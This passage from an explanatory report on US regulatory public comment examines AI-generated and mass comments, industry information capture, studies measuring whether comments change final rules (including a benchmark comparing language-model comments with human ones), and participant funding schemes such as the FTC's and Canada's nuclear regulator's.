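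With labels, readers would know that a comment belongs to a campaign or came from a computer. The Conference recommends flagging computer-generated comments where feasible, but IRS officials told GAO that they have no way to identify comments written with AI. Detection software makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of human-written comments, a docket with 40,000 of them would contain 800 false labels. Labels also would not show whether a comment's argument was sound. As Brookings points out, the Act requires only that the commenter be a person, and a person can submit text that software wrote. A California bill introduced in February 2026, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated feedback. That might protect a town council from large numbers of invented opinions, but it would be a poor rule for safety findings, because a correct objection to a risk assessment is useful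 regardless of who or what wrote it.

Disclosing sponsors would have helped in both the FCC and Los Angeles cases, where the public could not easily see who was paying. It would not have stopped the student, who apparently had no sponsor. The New York Attorney General recommended that advocacy groups make sure they have people's consent before commenting for them, and that agencies hold groups and their contractors accountable for what they submit. Such rules could burden small volunteer groups, and some donors have good reasons for privacy. The Administrative Conference suggests the simpler option of inviting organisers to file one letter with many signatures. The organiser is then usually obvious and staff have only one letter to read, though someone still has to check the signatures. The faulty counter on regulations.gov relied on numbers that submitters reported. Since its repair, a letter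 with 10,000 signatures presumably counts as one submission.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill (H.R. 9643), would make some of these measures compulsory. Agencies would have to verify as far as possible that a human had submitted each electronic comment, and label mass comments where practicable. They could post one copy from a campaign if they stated how many they had received. Each agency would need a policy on computer-generated comments within a year, but the bill leaves how to recognise them to a GAO study due a year after that. The bill would not require campaigns to name their sponsors. Comments that a contractor typed in by hand under stolen names would pass the verification, because a human submitted them.

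In July 2026 GAO recommended that the IRS adopt procedures for mass comments and comments written with AI. The Treasury disagreed, saying that its existing guidelines reflect extensive experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments.

The Administrative Conference wrote its 2021 recommendation before most people had access to AI that could draft a comment. In April 2026 it sought consultants for a new study of how agencies process comments, including their use of contractors and AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). The Conference's members are due to consider the results in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will probably have to handle several more huge dockets before they get new advice.

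## Industry dominance and overload with technical submissions

A few dozen long technical comments can burden an agency as much as a hundred thousand form letters. Software that finds copies doesn't help, because each comment is different and may raise a point the agency has to answer. On many technical rules, companies and their trade associations write most of these comments. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) argued that a party can gain control over a regulatory decision through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies, which she called information capture.

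### How information capture works

A company that might sue has good reason to raise every objection it can think of during the comment period, because it usually can't raise new ones in court. Courts also tend to disregard vague objections, so the company's lawyers add details and documents to each one.

The agency can't be sure which comments a judge will later consider significant, so the safest course is to answer nearly all of them at length, which also makes the final rule longer. The law requires only a concise explanation, but Wagner found no case of a court rejecting a rule because its explanation was too long or too hard to follow.

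Commenters can submit as much material as they like, unlike lawyers in appeals courts, who have to drop their weaker arguments to keep briefs under a length cap. Commenters also pay nothing towards the cost of reading what they send. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit complained that a record of more than 10,000 pages was "a sump in which the parties have deposited a sundry mass of materials".

Groups with little money then fall behind. Each new technical issue raises the cost of taking part, while the benefit shrinks because donors and reporters rarely care about sampling methods. Some groups never comment, and others give up halfway. The agency then hears mostly from industry, which is also the side most likely to sue.

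Information capture can happen without anyone intending it. In older theories of capture, officials favour an industry because they hope for jobs or political support, whereas information capture can happen even when officials try to resist it. Some parties may also cause it deliberately. As early as 1978, the economists Bruce Owen and Ronald Braeutigam advised companies to use information and litigation strategically.

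Wagner thinks some rules escape the problem. A rule in the news attracts groups on both sides, and they have to explain the main issues clearly to win over politicians and the public. She is more worried about routine pollution standards, which newspapers rarely cover.

### How long a large docket takes to read

Suppose, for illustration, that a docket contains 10,000 pages and an expert needs three minutes for each, or 500 hours in total. A 60-day comment period has about 43 weekdays, or 344 working hours, so one expert could read about two-thirds of the docket and would have no time left to write a comment. A trade association with ten experts could divide the pages and finish in 50 hours. Anyone who adds a 300-page attachment gives every reader another 15 hours of work.

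Agencies also struggle with the volume of technical submissions. An EPA employee described one rule that drew 481 commenters. A contractor spent 800 hours in one week starting to assemble and process the comments, and EPA staff spent 1,600 hours on them in one week, equivalent to 20 contractor employees and 40 EPA employees working full-time.

### An unexplained rule on storage tanks

Wagner's main example is a rule from the 1990s on toxic vapours from chemical storage tanks at petrochemical plants. The EPA required most tanks to have tightly sealed lids, and it told companies to have an employee look at the seals once a year for wear. It could have required monitors that sound an alarm, or regular checks with a gas detector. A company that found a leak had 45 days to fix it and could give itself two 30-day extensions. A seal that failed the day after an inspection could therefore leak for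 about 15 months before the company missed a deadline.

The final rule did not explain why the inspections were so infrequent or indicate that anyone had objected. The storage tank rule was part of a larger package that ran to 187 pages as proposed and 223 in its final version. The EPA's response to comments on the package covered more than 100 disputed issues. The tank rule alone drew comments from 22 companies and industry associations, two public interest groups, and four states or associations of state regulators.

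Wagner suspects that the six non-industry commenters could not keep up with so many disputes at once. She also suggests that the EPA, which had a legal deadline, may have conceded this point to get agreement on others. Both explanations are guesses, because the record would look the same if everyone involved had thought a yearly check was enough.

### The air toxics study

Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, looked for the same imbalance in 90 of the EPA's air toxics standards, each covering one industry, such as boat building or coke ovens. They used each docket's index to count who had contacted the EPA and who had commented, and the preambles to the final rules to identify significant changes. They also tracked what happened to the rules afterwards.

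The largest imbalance came before the EPA published its proposals, when industry averaged 84 recorded contacts with the agency per rule and public interest groups averaged 0.7. Agencies have a strong incentive to settle details early, because a big change after the proposal may require another round of notice and comment. They generally don't have to record these early conversations, so the true numbers may be higher. One company official told the legal scholar Cary Coglianese about spending roughly nine months drafting a regulation and preamble for the EPA. The company delivered the 300-page document before the agency had really started work.

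Once comments opened, industry supplied 81 percent of them and public interest groups 4 percent. According to preliminary figures from the same project, which Wagner reported in 2010, the EPA then made an average of more than ten changes that weakened each rule and two that strengthened it.

The count of changes is the weakest part of this evidence. It treats an easier reporting deadline the same as a higher emission limit, and Wagner acknowledged that the importance of the concessions was still unclear. Wagner and colleagues also discuss the possibility that the EPA proposed stricter rules than it wanted because it expected industry to push back. The participation figures are harder to dismiss, and they resemble Coglianese's results for EPA hazardous waste rules, in which businesses took part in 96 percent of the rules and national environmental groups in 44 percent.

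The imbalance can grow again after a rule is final. Coglianese found that 267 individuals and groups had commented on a wood-preserving rule, but only three groups went to court over it. Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund had won some of their points during the rulemaking and stayed out of the lawsuit, which then undercut those points.

### The harmless explanation

Industry may dominate because it knows the most and has the most to lose. The law tells the EPA to base its air toxics limits on what the cleanest plants in each industry already achieve, and the companies that run those plants have that data. An EPA official told Coglianese that without early help from industry, the agency would be writing ridiculous rules out of textbooks. Costs are also concentrated. An environmental group has some interest in all 90 standards, while a boat builder may care about only the one that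 could affect its profits for years.

This probably explains much of industry's share, but accurate comments from one side can still make a rule worse. Suppose a proposal contains 20 errors, of which ten make it too strict and ten make it too lenient. Companies find and prove eight of the errors that make it too strict, and the agency correctly fixes them. Nobody looks for the errors that make it too lenient. The final rule has fewer errors than the proposal, but ten of the remaining 12 favour industry.

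### How organisations and individuals comment

Commenters outside industry also send long comments on many issues at once. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) analysed 88,925 comments on five federal climate and energy proposals, covering subjects from power lines to clothes washers. They drew up lists of technical terms and counted how often each kind of commenter used them.

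Large organisations on both sides, such as the Sierra Club and the American Gas Association, covered many topics in detail. Holm and Goodwin call this "packing the record" and think its purpose is partly to prepare for lawsuits. They expect the Supreme Court's ruling in *Ohio v. EPA* to encourage it, because in that case one poorly answered objection was enough to halt a rule. Smaller groups tended to focus on a single issue and often signed joint letters.

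Individuals mostly sent form letters based on fewer than ten templates, and the great majority of these were about climate change. One retired man began by writing that he had commuted by bicycle for more than 40 years in five metropolitan areas, and that drivers' behaviour since the pandemic had made cycling harder. The rest of his comment was copied from a campaign letter. It was more technical, but only the first paragraph contained information that the Department of Transportation could not find in thousands of other comments.

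The study's word counts show that a comment mentions a topic, but not whether its argument is good or whether the writer plans to sue. Holm and Goodwin did not choose the five proposals to be representative, and both work for the Center for Progressive Reform, which wants the public to have more influence on regulation. Still, the results suggest that the ability to overload a record depends on money and staff, which a few environmental groups also have. But those groups often do not comment on the obscure rules that worry Wagner.

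### Contrary evidence from AI dockets

If businesses overwhelm agencies with technical evidence, their comments should contain a lot of it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, using comments from 40 federal dockets about artificial intelligence. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, comments under two pages, and some others. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited.

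Businesses made fewer citations than every other kind of organisation, and only individuals made fewer. Comments of equal length from trade associations, governments, civil society groups and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. Businesses were not unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities, civil society groups and companies, accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

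Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. Their study shows that outsiders can bring plenty of documented evidence to AI policy and that many businesses make claims to officials without supporting evidence, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory.

The comparison holds length constant, but much of her worry is about length. In the study's model, citations rise faster than word count. A business comment twice as long as one from a civil society group would be expected to contain about as many citations, and one four times as long would contain about two and a half times as many.

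Counting citations also misses information that only a company has. A developer that submitted unpublished test results for its own AI system would give officials valuable evidence, but the study would count none of it unless the comment cited a source. The researchers looked only at the first attachment to each submission, because the others were mostly duplicates or supporting material such as research papers. This left out much of the supporting material that fills up a technical docket.

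Trade associations, which often speak for companies, are a separate category in the study and cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. A company may leave heavily documented comments to its association.

Finally, many of the dockets were requests for information that have not led to a regulation. With no rule to challenge, commenters lack the main incentive to submit everything, which is to preserve their objections for court. The study also did not measure the citations' effect on officials or cover what companies told them in meetings.

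### Signs of overload

An official or an outside reader can look for the following signs, several of which come from Wagner's description of excessive information. Each can have a harmless cause, so one sign alone proves little.

| Sign | Where to look | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| One side sent most of the comments and attachments | Docket index | Only that side has the data |
| Long comments repeat themselves or mix central issues with trivial ones | The comments | Several companies have the same problem |
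| Only specialists can follow the text, and nobody has summarised it for others | Comments and preamble | The subject is difficult |
| Groups that took part early have disappeared | Later comments, parties to lawsuits | The agency dealt with their concerns |
| A lenient provision has no explanation and drew no objection | Final preamble | Nobody thought it mattered |
| Hundreds of pages cover compliance, with almost nothing on health | Proposal and final rule | The law bases the limit on available technology |
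| Nearly all the changes after comment favour one side | Proposal compared with final rule | The proposal was too strict |

An official could estimate how much of a docket is padding by picking ten attachments at random and checking whether each one bears on a number or requirement in the proposal. If none of the ten does, probably no more than about a quarter of all the attachments are relevant. Someone still has to find the relevant ones, because they may include the best objection to the proposal.

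## Measuring whether comments change decisions

Even when industry sends most of the comments and gets most of the changes, the comments may not have produced the changes. Suppose an agency proposes a limit of 10 ppm for a solvent, a union asks for 7.5, and the final limit is 7.5. The union may have persuaded the agency. The agency's scientists may have preferred 7.5 all along and proposed 10 to see how people would react. Or a manufacturer may have told officials months earlier that it could accept 7.5. The docket could look much the same in all three cases.

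### Other explanations for a match

Private contact with officials before an agency proposes a rule is common, at least in some fields. In *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, Susan Webb Yackee (2012) surveyed people who had commented on 19 transport rules before the agencies proposed them. Of the 126 who answered a question about off-the-record contact, 49 said they had talked to officials, mostly face to face. About half of those 49 thought the conversations had a moderate to large effect. Yackee found that these contacts still mattered after she accounted for written comments. But she measured influence by asking participants to rate their own, and people who got what they wanted may overstate the effect of their conversations.

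The White House can also change a rule after comments close. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that the Office of Management and Budget reviewed, and found that lobbying there was associated with changes. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (Yackee, 2019), a review of the field, reports that the text of rules that attracted such lobbying changed by an average of 18 percent during the final review. Someone who compares only the proposal with the final rule might credit a comment for a change the White House requested.

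An agency might also propose more than it wants so that it has something to concede, as Wagner and colleagues suspected of some air toxics rules. Du, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Comments that Count*, tried to rule this out using share prices. They studied 25 corporate governance rules from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and linked each important change to the letters the SEC cited when explaining it. When companies had asked for changes that favoured managers and the SEC cited their letters in making them, their shares fell by 0.7 percent relative to the market over the three days around the final rule's release. Shares in companies whose letters had no such success rose by about the same amount. Du and colleagues argue that prices would not have moved if the SEC had planned to retreat and investors had expected it. The price changes suggest that investors were surprised,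 but the SEC could have planned the concessions without investors knowing.

A comment may change a decision because officials fear a lawsuit rather than because it persuaded them. Libgober and Rashin (2023), in *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, read 300 comments on 30 financial rules and found that 80 percent contained only information. Few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. This is some evidence that comments work by persuasion, although officials may worry that a large bank will sue even if its comment doesn't mention it.

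### Studies that relied on human readers

The best-known early result comes from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. It found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and that other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

In studies like this, people typically read each comment and decide whether the writer wants more regulation, less, or about the same. They classify the change between two versions of the rule in the same way, then check whether it matches what the commenters wanted. This works well enough for a simple rule. But if an agency tightens an emission limit and also gives factories three more years to meet it, one score for the whole rule doesn't show what happened to each request.

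In a study of rules with large economic effects, Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests for clearer language succeeded more than half the time, while requests for a different policy succeeded significantly less often. Counting both kinds of success alike overstates how open agencies are to persuasion.

Costa, Desmarais and Hird (2019), in *Public Comments' Influence on Science Use in U.S. Rulemaking*, came closer to the subject of safety findings. They compared the research cited in the EPA's regulatory impact analyses (its assessments of a rule's likely effects) before and after public comment on one major rule on toxic air pollution. They also used software to measure how closely the text of comments resembled the research the EPA used. Members of Congress and industry groups had the strongest effect on what changed. The study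 covers only one rule, and an agency can add a study to its references without changing any of its conclusions.

Kinnard (2026), in *Why Comment?*, found a less political pattern at the SEC. From 2010 to 2022, the SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to other members of Congress, but it responded more to better comments. The two results are compatible because Congress may have more influence than ordinary commenters even if its powerful members get no more attention than its junior ones. Kinnard also measured citations in final rules, whereas Costa and colleagues measured the research behind one.

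Influence may be easier to find outside the formal comment period. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) studied 125 rules from three programmes, including federal workplace safety standards and the EPA's rules on chemical testing. It found a good deal of influential participation before and after the comment period, though this varied greatly from one agency to another.

### What a citation is worth

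In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love tested whether commenters are right to take a citation in an agency's preamble as a sign of success, using 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. According to Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026), Love found that roughly two-thirds of comment citations came with no responsive change to the rule's text.

So a group can't use its number of citations to show its members how much it achieved. The agencies didn't necessarily ignore two-thirds of the comments they cited, since a good rejection often cites the comment.

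### Following each requirement

Several recent studies break rules into obligations, which are single instructions such as "the operator must inspect the equipment". Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions. Only 32 percent of the proposed obligations survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared and about 2,050 survived with modifications, while agencies added about 6,700 that had no counterpart in the proposals. The survival rate was 57 percent at the Treasury and 19 percent at the Department of the Interior.

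Leahey concludes that rulemaking works more like a filter than line-by-line editing. But he did not connect the changes to comments, so his figures show how much rules change but not why. He also acknowledges that his method can count an obligation as gone when the agency has only reworded it.

Fan and Yao linked public comments to changes in EPA rules. They used AI to extract obligations from 36 rulemakings and match them with 70,075 comments, and checked samples of the output by hand. They got 12,243 proposed obligations from 29 of the rulemakings. Commenters had addressed 684 of these, and five or more commenters had addressed 168. The EPA revised 69.0 percent of the 168, compared with 51.5 percent of the rest.

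That gap could arise even if comments had no effect. Suppose two rules have 100 obligations each, and the agency revises 80 percent of them in a controversial rule and 40 percent in a quiet one. Commenters address 20 obligations in the controversial rule and five in the quiet one, and within each rule the agency revises these at the same rate as the others. Across both rules, the agency revises 72 percent of the obligations that drew comments and 58 percent of those that did not, only because most of the obligations that drew comments are in the rule it revised more heavily.

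When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the effect was smaller and statistically inconclusive. The odds that the EPA would revise an obligation were 1.54 times as high if five or more commenters had addressed it, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 2.87. An obligation that otherwise had a 51.5 percent chance of revision would have about a 62 percent chance, with a plausible range of 47 to 75 percent. The study included too few heavily discussed obligations to establish whether comments have an effect within a rule.

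Comments seem unlikely to drive most revisions. Even if the EPA had revised all 684 obligations that commenters addressed, about 89 percent of the obligations it revised would have had no matching comment. Officials may have changed those obligations after White House review, to meet a deadline, or because they noticed a problem themselves. The AI may also have missed relevant comments, and Fan and Yao did not measure how many.

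Opposition did not seem to matter more than support. The EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some obligations were in both groups. One would expect this result if officials don't treat comments as votes, but supporters and opponents may also have written about different kinds of obligation.

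Their checks also showed that software can badly misjudge the importance of a change. The software had sorted revisions into minor edits and substantive changes by comparing the wording. But replacing "annually" with "monthly" changes only one word and means 11 more inspections a year. When the two researchers read 116 heavily discussed obligations themselves and asked whether a company would have to behave differently, the number of minor edits fell from 58 to 15.

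### Agreement before anyone has commented

Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker (2026), in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, measured how much each group agreed with a proposal before it wrote in. They used AI to read more than 65,000 letters on 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The SEC asks numbered questions in its proposals, so the researchers could match about 395,000 answers to specific questions and compare each answer with the proposed text and the eventual outcome.

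Companies agreed with the proposed text 64 percent of the time and ordinary investors 39 percent. After controlling for the question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with a proposal. This gap shrank to 1.2 points for the provisions the SEC adopted. Much of the companies' agreement with the final rules existed before their letters arrived, so someone who looked only at those rules might wrongly credit the letters for it.

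Meetings may explain some of this. Companies that met SEC officials were 7.2 percentage points more likely to agree with proposals. About 15 percent of companies' comments came from writers who had met officials, compared with about 1 percent of those from ordinary investors. But a company may also ask for a meeting because it likes what the SEC is planning.

Ordinary investors were most likely to agree with the outcome when the SEC dropped a provision, at about 7 points above average. Downing and colleagues suggest that dropping a provision is often easier than rewriting it. They do not claim that the letters caused any of these outcomes. People are more likely to write when they are unhappy, so the ordinary investors who sent letters may have disliked the SEC's proposals more than those who did not write.

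### Wording that appears in the final rule

The largest collection of comments so far, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), contains 42.3 million comments sent to 44 federal agencies from 2016 to 2026. About 30.6 million went to the Federal Communications Commission. Spangher, Peale and colleagues grouped near-identical letters so that huge campaigns would not dominate the results, and used AI to link comments with proposed provisions, agencies' responses and final provisions.

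Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. Most of the rest got an acknowledgement or an unclear reply. Where a comment was paired with a matching provision that the agency had modified, the agency used the comment's wording in 10.8 percent of pairs and responded to the substance in its own words in another 11.8 percent. For new provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 percent.

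These figures leave out comments on provisions that the agency kept unchanged, so they don't measure a commenter's chance of success. The dockets with both a proposed and a final rule contain about 80,000 unchanged provisions and about 12,500 modified ones. The AI also made some mistakes. When people checked a sample of its claims that an agency had adopted a comment's wording, 80 percent were correct.

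Shared wording is better evidence of influence than a shared opinion, because two people are less likely to arrive at the same sentence independently. But the agency and the commenter may both have copied an engineering standard, or the commenter may have given officials the same sentence in a meeting a year earlier. The matches are at least consistent with what agencies said about the comments. Agencies took up the wording of 74 percent of the comments they said they agreed with and 2.6 percent of those they said they disagreed with. Spangher and colleagues conclude that comments substantially affect rules. That is probably true in some cases, but a textual match can't show whether a comment influenced the agency or the agency already agreed with it.

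### How AI-written comments compare

Spangher and colleagues also used 558 of the dockets to build a test called DOCKETBench. They gave five language models proposed rules, asked how each rule should change, and compared the answers with real comments. Only 18 to 30 percent of the models' points matched a point a person had made. The models were much better at imitating how people argue and write, where 65 to 82 percent of the features matched.

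The models' comments were also spread too evenly across provisions. They covered 78 to 99 percent of the provisions in a docket, while people's comments covered 46 percent and concentrated on a few. One model, GPT-5 mini, opposed the proposal outright in 5 percent of its points, compared with 30 percent for people. It made procedural arguments 60 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for people, and hardly ever drew on anything resembling experience.

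Most of the models agreed least with labour unions. Three-quarters of the unions' points concerned safety, compared with 6 percent of the models'. Telling a model to write as a union changed its position more than its arguments. Giving GPT-5 facts from comments in other dockets helped more. The share of its points that matched rose from 18.1 to 24.7 percent, so it may have lacked information more than instructions. GPT-5 was the newest model in the test, and the models available by late 2026 would probably do better.

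Good comments can still score low. Between 55 and 63 percent of the models' points were on a subject that people had raised but made an argument that nobody had made. Many of these arguments may be trivial or wrong, but this group would also include any argument that identified an error every human commenter missed. These are the arguments worth checking when reviewing a safety finding, but the researchers did not assess whether they were correct or test whether agencies respond to AI-written comments.

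### Why the results seem to conflict

The headline figures range from agencies ignoring most comments to agencies copying their words, but researchers were often counting different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | Comments with whole rules | Business influenced rules; others did not |
| Shapiro | Issues raised with changes made | Changes on 42% of issues |
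| Love | Citations with changes to the text | About two-thirds had no responsive change |
| Leahey | Proposed with final obligations, ignoring comments | 32% survived |
| Fan and Yao | Obligations with the number of commenters on each | 69.0% revised with five or more, 51.5% otherwise; unclear within a rule |
| Downing and colleagues | Answers with proposals and outcomes | Companies' advantage was mostly at the proposal stage |
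| Spangher and colleagues | Comments with provisions that changed | Wording taken up in 11–26% of pairs |

Counting changed documents rather than successful objections can make a weak effect look strong. If each document attracts ten independent objections, and each objection has a 10 percent chance of producing a change, about 65 percent of documents will change at least once. A researcher who counts documents will then report that comments usually work, even though most objections fail. This is one reason to be careful with the finding that comments changed 62 percent of environmental impact statements.

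Love found that about a third of citations reflected a change, and agencies in DOCKET fully or partly agreed with 36 percent of the comments they answered. These measures differ, but both suggest that agencies reject, or at least do not act on, most of the comments they answer.

The figures for obligations conflict, probably because researchers match sentences in different ways. About 68 percent of proposed obligations had no recognisable match in the final rule in Leahey's data, 43 percent in DOCKET and less than 2 percent in Fan and Yao's. The EPA may differ from other agencies, but not by enough to explain this gap. When Fan and Yao counted an obligation as preserved only if it stayed in the same numbered section, the share they classed as modified rose from 27 to 62 percent, because the EPA often renumbers sections. Until researchers settle on a method, it would be unwise to quote any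 of these survival rates without saying how the text was matched.

The results on business are consistent if companies get much of their influence before an agency proposes a rule. Companies would then agree with final rules more often than other people do, as Yackee and Yackee might suggest, while their letters made a smaller difference. The SEC data fit this explanation best. The explanation may not hold for every subject, since Du and colleagues found that companies' letters on corporate governance won more changes than academics' letters. The effects of mass campaigns may be even harder to detect in these comparisons if, as Judge-Lord thinks, the campaigns work mostly indirectly, by attracting the attention of Congress.

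### How much of this concerns safety findings

Very little of this research measures whether comments correct technical errors. The SEC studies are about financial policy. The studies of obligations measure what companies must do, which depends on choices about cost, deadlines and enforcement as well as on the safety finding. Seven of Fan and Yao's 36 rulemakings dropped out because they yielded no obligations, and some of these were endangerment findings, which are among the clearest examples of safety findings. Spangher and colleagues note that they did not analyse comments that challenge an agency's reasoning, for example by claiming that it relied on the wrong scientific result.

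Changes in a rule's text can therefore be a poor guide to whether comments changed the agency's scientific findings. An agency might accept that it underestimated a solvent's toxicity but keep the limit at 10 ppm because no factory can go lower, and a study of obligations would record no change. Another agency might reject every scientific criticism but raise the limit for political reasons, and this would count as responsiveness to the companies that had asked for the increase.

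Costa and colleagues come closest to measuring an effect on the evidence, but they studied only one rule. A better study would collect the errors that commenters alleged in, say, 50 draft risk assessments. Independent scientists who didn't know how the agency had responded would judge which allegations were correct. Researchers could then check whether the agency revised its drafts more often in response to correct allegations than incorrect ones. It would also help if officials recorded, before opening a draft to comment, which parts they already expected to change. No one appears to have done this on any significant scale.

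### Judging one comment

Statistics can't settle whether a particular comment mattered, but the docket often contains enough to make a reasonable guess. These questions are in roughly the order in which to ask them:

1. What exactly did the comment ask for, and why? Write this down before reading the final rule, because it is easy to find a match afterwards in a vague request.
2. What changed? Compare the numbers, definitions and deadlines, and read the risk assessment as well as the rule.
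3. Was the agency already considering the change? Look for it in the proposal's list of alternatives, its questions to the public, earlier drafts and previous rules.
4. Who else asked for it? If 40 commenters made the same request, the most that one of them can usually claim is a share of the credit.
5. Did the agency give the comment's reason? A citation alone is weak evidence. A statement that the agency agrees and has corrected the error is much stronger.
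6. Does the final document contain something distinctive from the comment, such as an unusual calculation or a dataset that nobody else mentioned?
7. Who talked to the agency in private? Check the docket for notes of meetings and, if it contains the draft that went to the White House, compare that with the final rule.
8. What else happened in the meantime? A new president, a court ruling or a new study may explain the change better.
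9. If nothing changed, did the agency do any extra work? It may have run another calculation, explained an assumption or given a court a reason to examine the decision.

In the solvent example, the union would have a strong claim if it alone had pointed out that the rats' daily exposure was shorter than a work shift, and the agency had then adjusted for this and arrived at 7.5 ppm. Its claim would be weak if the agency had got the same number from a new study the union never mentioned. The British respondent who asked about alpha radiation from the UK HPR1000 reactor has a good claim only under the last question, because the regulator rechecked its figures but kept its conclusion.

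## Making participation less unequal

People stay out of proceedings for different reasons. A longer comment period doesn't help a residents' group that can't pay a toxicologist, and a grant does little for a well-funded group if officials settled the main points a year earlier.

### Paying people to take part

In 1975 Congress let the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, pay the legal fees, expert fees and other costs of people taking part in its rulemakings. Applicants had to represent an interest that the agency needed to hear and would otherwise miss, and they had to be unable to pay these costs themselves. GAO's *Fiscal Controls in the Federal Trade Commission's Public Participation Program* (1979) counted about $1.9 million in funding for 64 participants in 18 rulemakings by June 1979. The programme cost an estimated $93,000 to run in fiscal year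 1979, about a quarter of what the FTC expected to award that year.

Funding changed who took part in agency proceedings. Boyer (1981), in *Funding Public Participation In Agency Proceedings*, found that awards for lawyers averaged just under $50,000 per proceeding and let consumer groups master records they probably could not otherwise have afforded to read. In two proceedings that reached final oral argument, seven people spoke for consumer groups and nine for industry. Boyer could not determine whether the paid participants had changed the final rules, because he had no objective measure of influence.

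Eight groups received about 65 percent of the money. Groups that applied at least three times succeeded more than 80 percent of the time, partly because the FTC wanted competent lawyers and sound research, which experienced groups could supply. Boyer thought spreading the money more widely would make the advocacy less effective.

The FTC also had some control over its critics. The bureau that first handled applications for funding often sponsored the rules in question, and it refused to pay for evidence that would duplicate the record. When it rejected parts of the Center for Auto Safety's plans on mobile homes as duplicative, the group replied that it could not answer without seeing what the staff intended to submit. The test of financial need was also loose. An association of mobile home owners with an expected income of $510,000 received nearly $30,000 after explaining that it had budgeted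 its own money for other things.

A newspaper columnist called the programme a "slush fund", and senators complained that it paid groups that agreed with the agency. In 1980 Congress capped what any one participant could receive and reserved a quarter of the money for businesses, with small firms in mind. Congress repealed the agency's power to make these payments in 1994.

Other agencies tried similar schemes. The Department of Transportation began a one-year trial in vehicle safety proceedings, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *DOT Establishes Demonstration Assistance Program for Indigent Participants in Agency Proceedings* (1977). Tobias, in *Great Expectations and Mismatched Compensation*, counted fourteen agencies that experimented with such schemes. Many had doubtful legal authority to do so. GAO's *Review of Programs for Reimbursement for Public Participation in Federal Rulemaking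 Proceedings* (1981) named only four with specific permission from Congress.

Canada's scheme has lasted longer. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), which licenses reactors and uranium mines, has paid participants since 2011. It recovers the money from the companies it licenses, according to its *Details on transfer payment programs*. Outside experts review the funding applications, which reduces the regulator's power to pick friendly critics, although a CNSC vice-president makes the final decision.

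CNSC's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation* (2015) looked at seven hearings with 187 interventions from outsiders. The 31 funded interventions drew 44 percent of the commissioners' 1,467 questions, or about 21 each, compared with about five for each of the rest. This does not prove that funding improved the interventions, because the reviewers choose applicants who promise new information, and commissioners sometimes ask questions to clear up an error.

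One case from the evaluation is more persuasive. The Canadian Environmental Law Association received C$4,500 to examine emergency planning at the Pickering nuclear station near Toronto. It objected that the operator had not shown that it had workable evacuation plans or had distributed enough potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid from radioactive iodine. Commissioners asked 12 questions about the submission, and much of their later direction on off-site emergency planning reflected that discussion. Staff had nominated the case as a success, so it is probably not typical.

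The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC)'s Participant Funding Program has had trouble attracting scientists, who told evaluators that the sums were low and the deadlines too short for research. The program spent only C$505,944 of the C$2.8 million budgeted for its first three years, according to CNSC's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report* (2015). Indigenous groups received 54 percent of the spending, non-profit organisations 44 percent and individuals 2 percent.

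Awards have since grown. CNSC's *Participant funding for regulatory oversight reports for the 2024 calendar year* (2025) approved up to C$494,467 for outsiders to review the regulator's reports on how safely its licensees had operated. For one report covering 2023, CNSC's *Participant Funding Program decision* (2024) divided C$90,256 among eight groups, with the largest award, C$20,098, going to the Algonquins of Pikwakanagan First Nation. In 2026, CNSC (2026) agreed to give the Radiation Safety Institute of Canada C$12,000 to take part in a licensee's mid-term review.

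California's utilities regulator pays groups that made a substantial contribution to a case once it has decided the case. This avoids paying for useless work, but a small group has to cover its own costs first and may never be repaid. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How Intervenor Compensation Strengthens Utility Decision-Making* treats the timing of payment as a structural issue in such programmes.

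### Supplying expertise

Holm and Goodwin distinguish arguments based on technical expertise, on balancing competing interests, and on a community's experience. They argue that courts mainly hold agencies to account for ignoring the first two kinds. People who can describe only what happens on their street are therefore at a disadvantage even when they comment.

Since the 1980s the EPA has offered technical assistance grants, initially of up to $50,000, to communities near the worst toxic waste sites. The grants pay for an independent adviser who explains the site studies and helps residents respond. A group must contribute a share of the cost and handle the paperwork, which can exclude the poorest groups. It can't spend the grant on new sampling, so an adviser who suspects that the original measurements were wrong can't use the money to check them.

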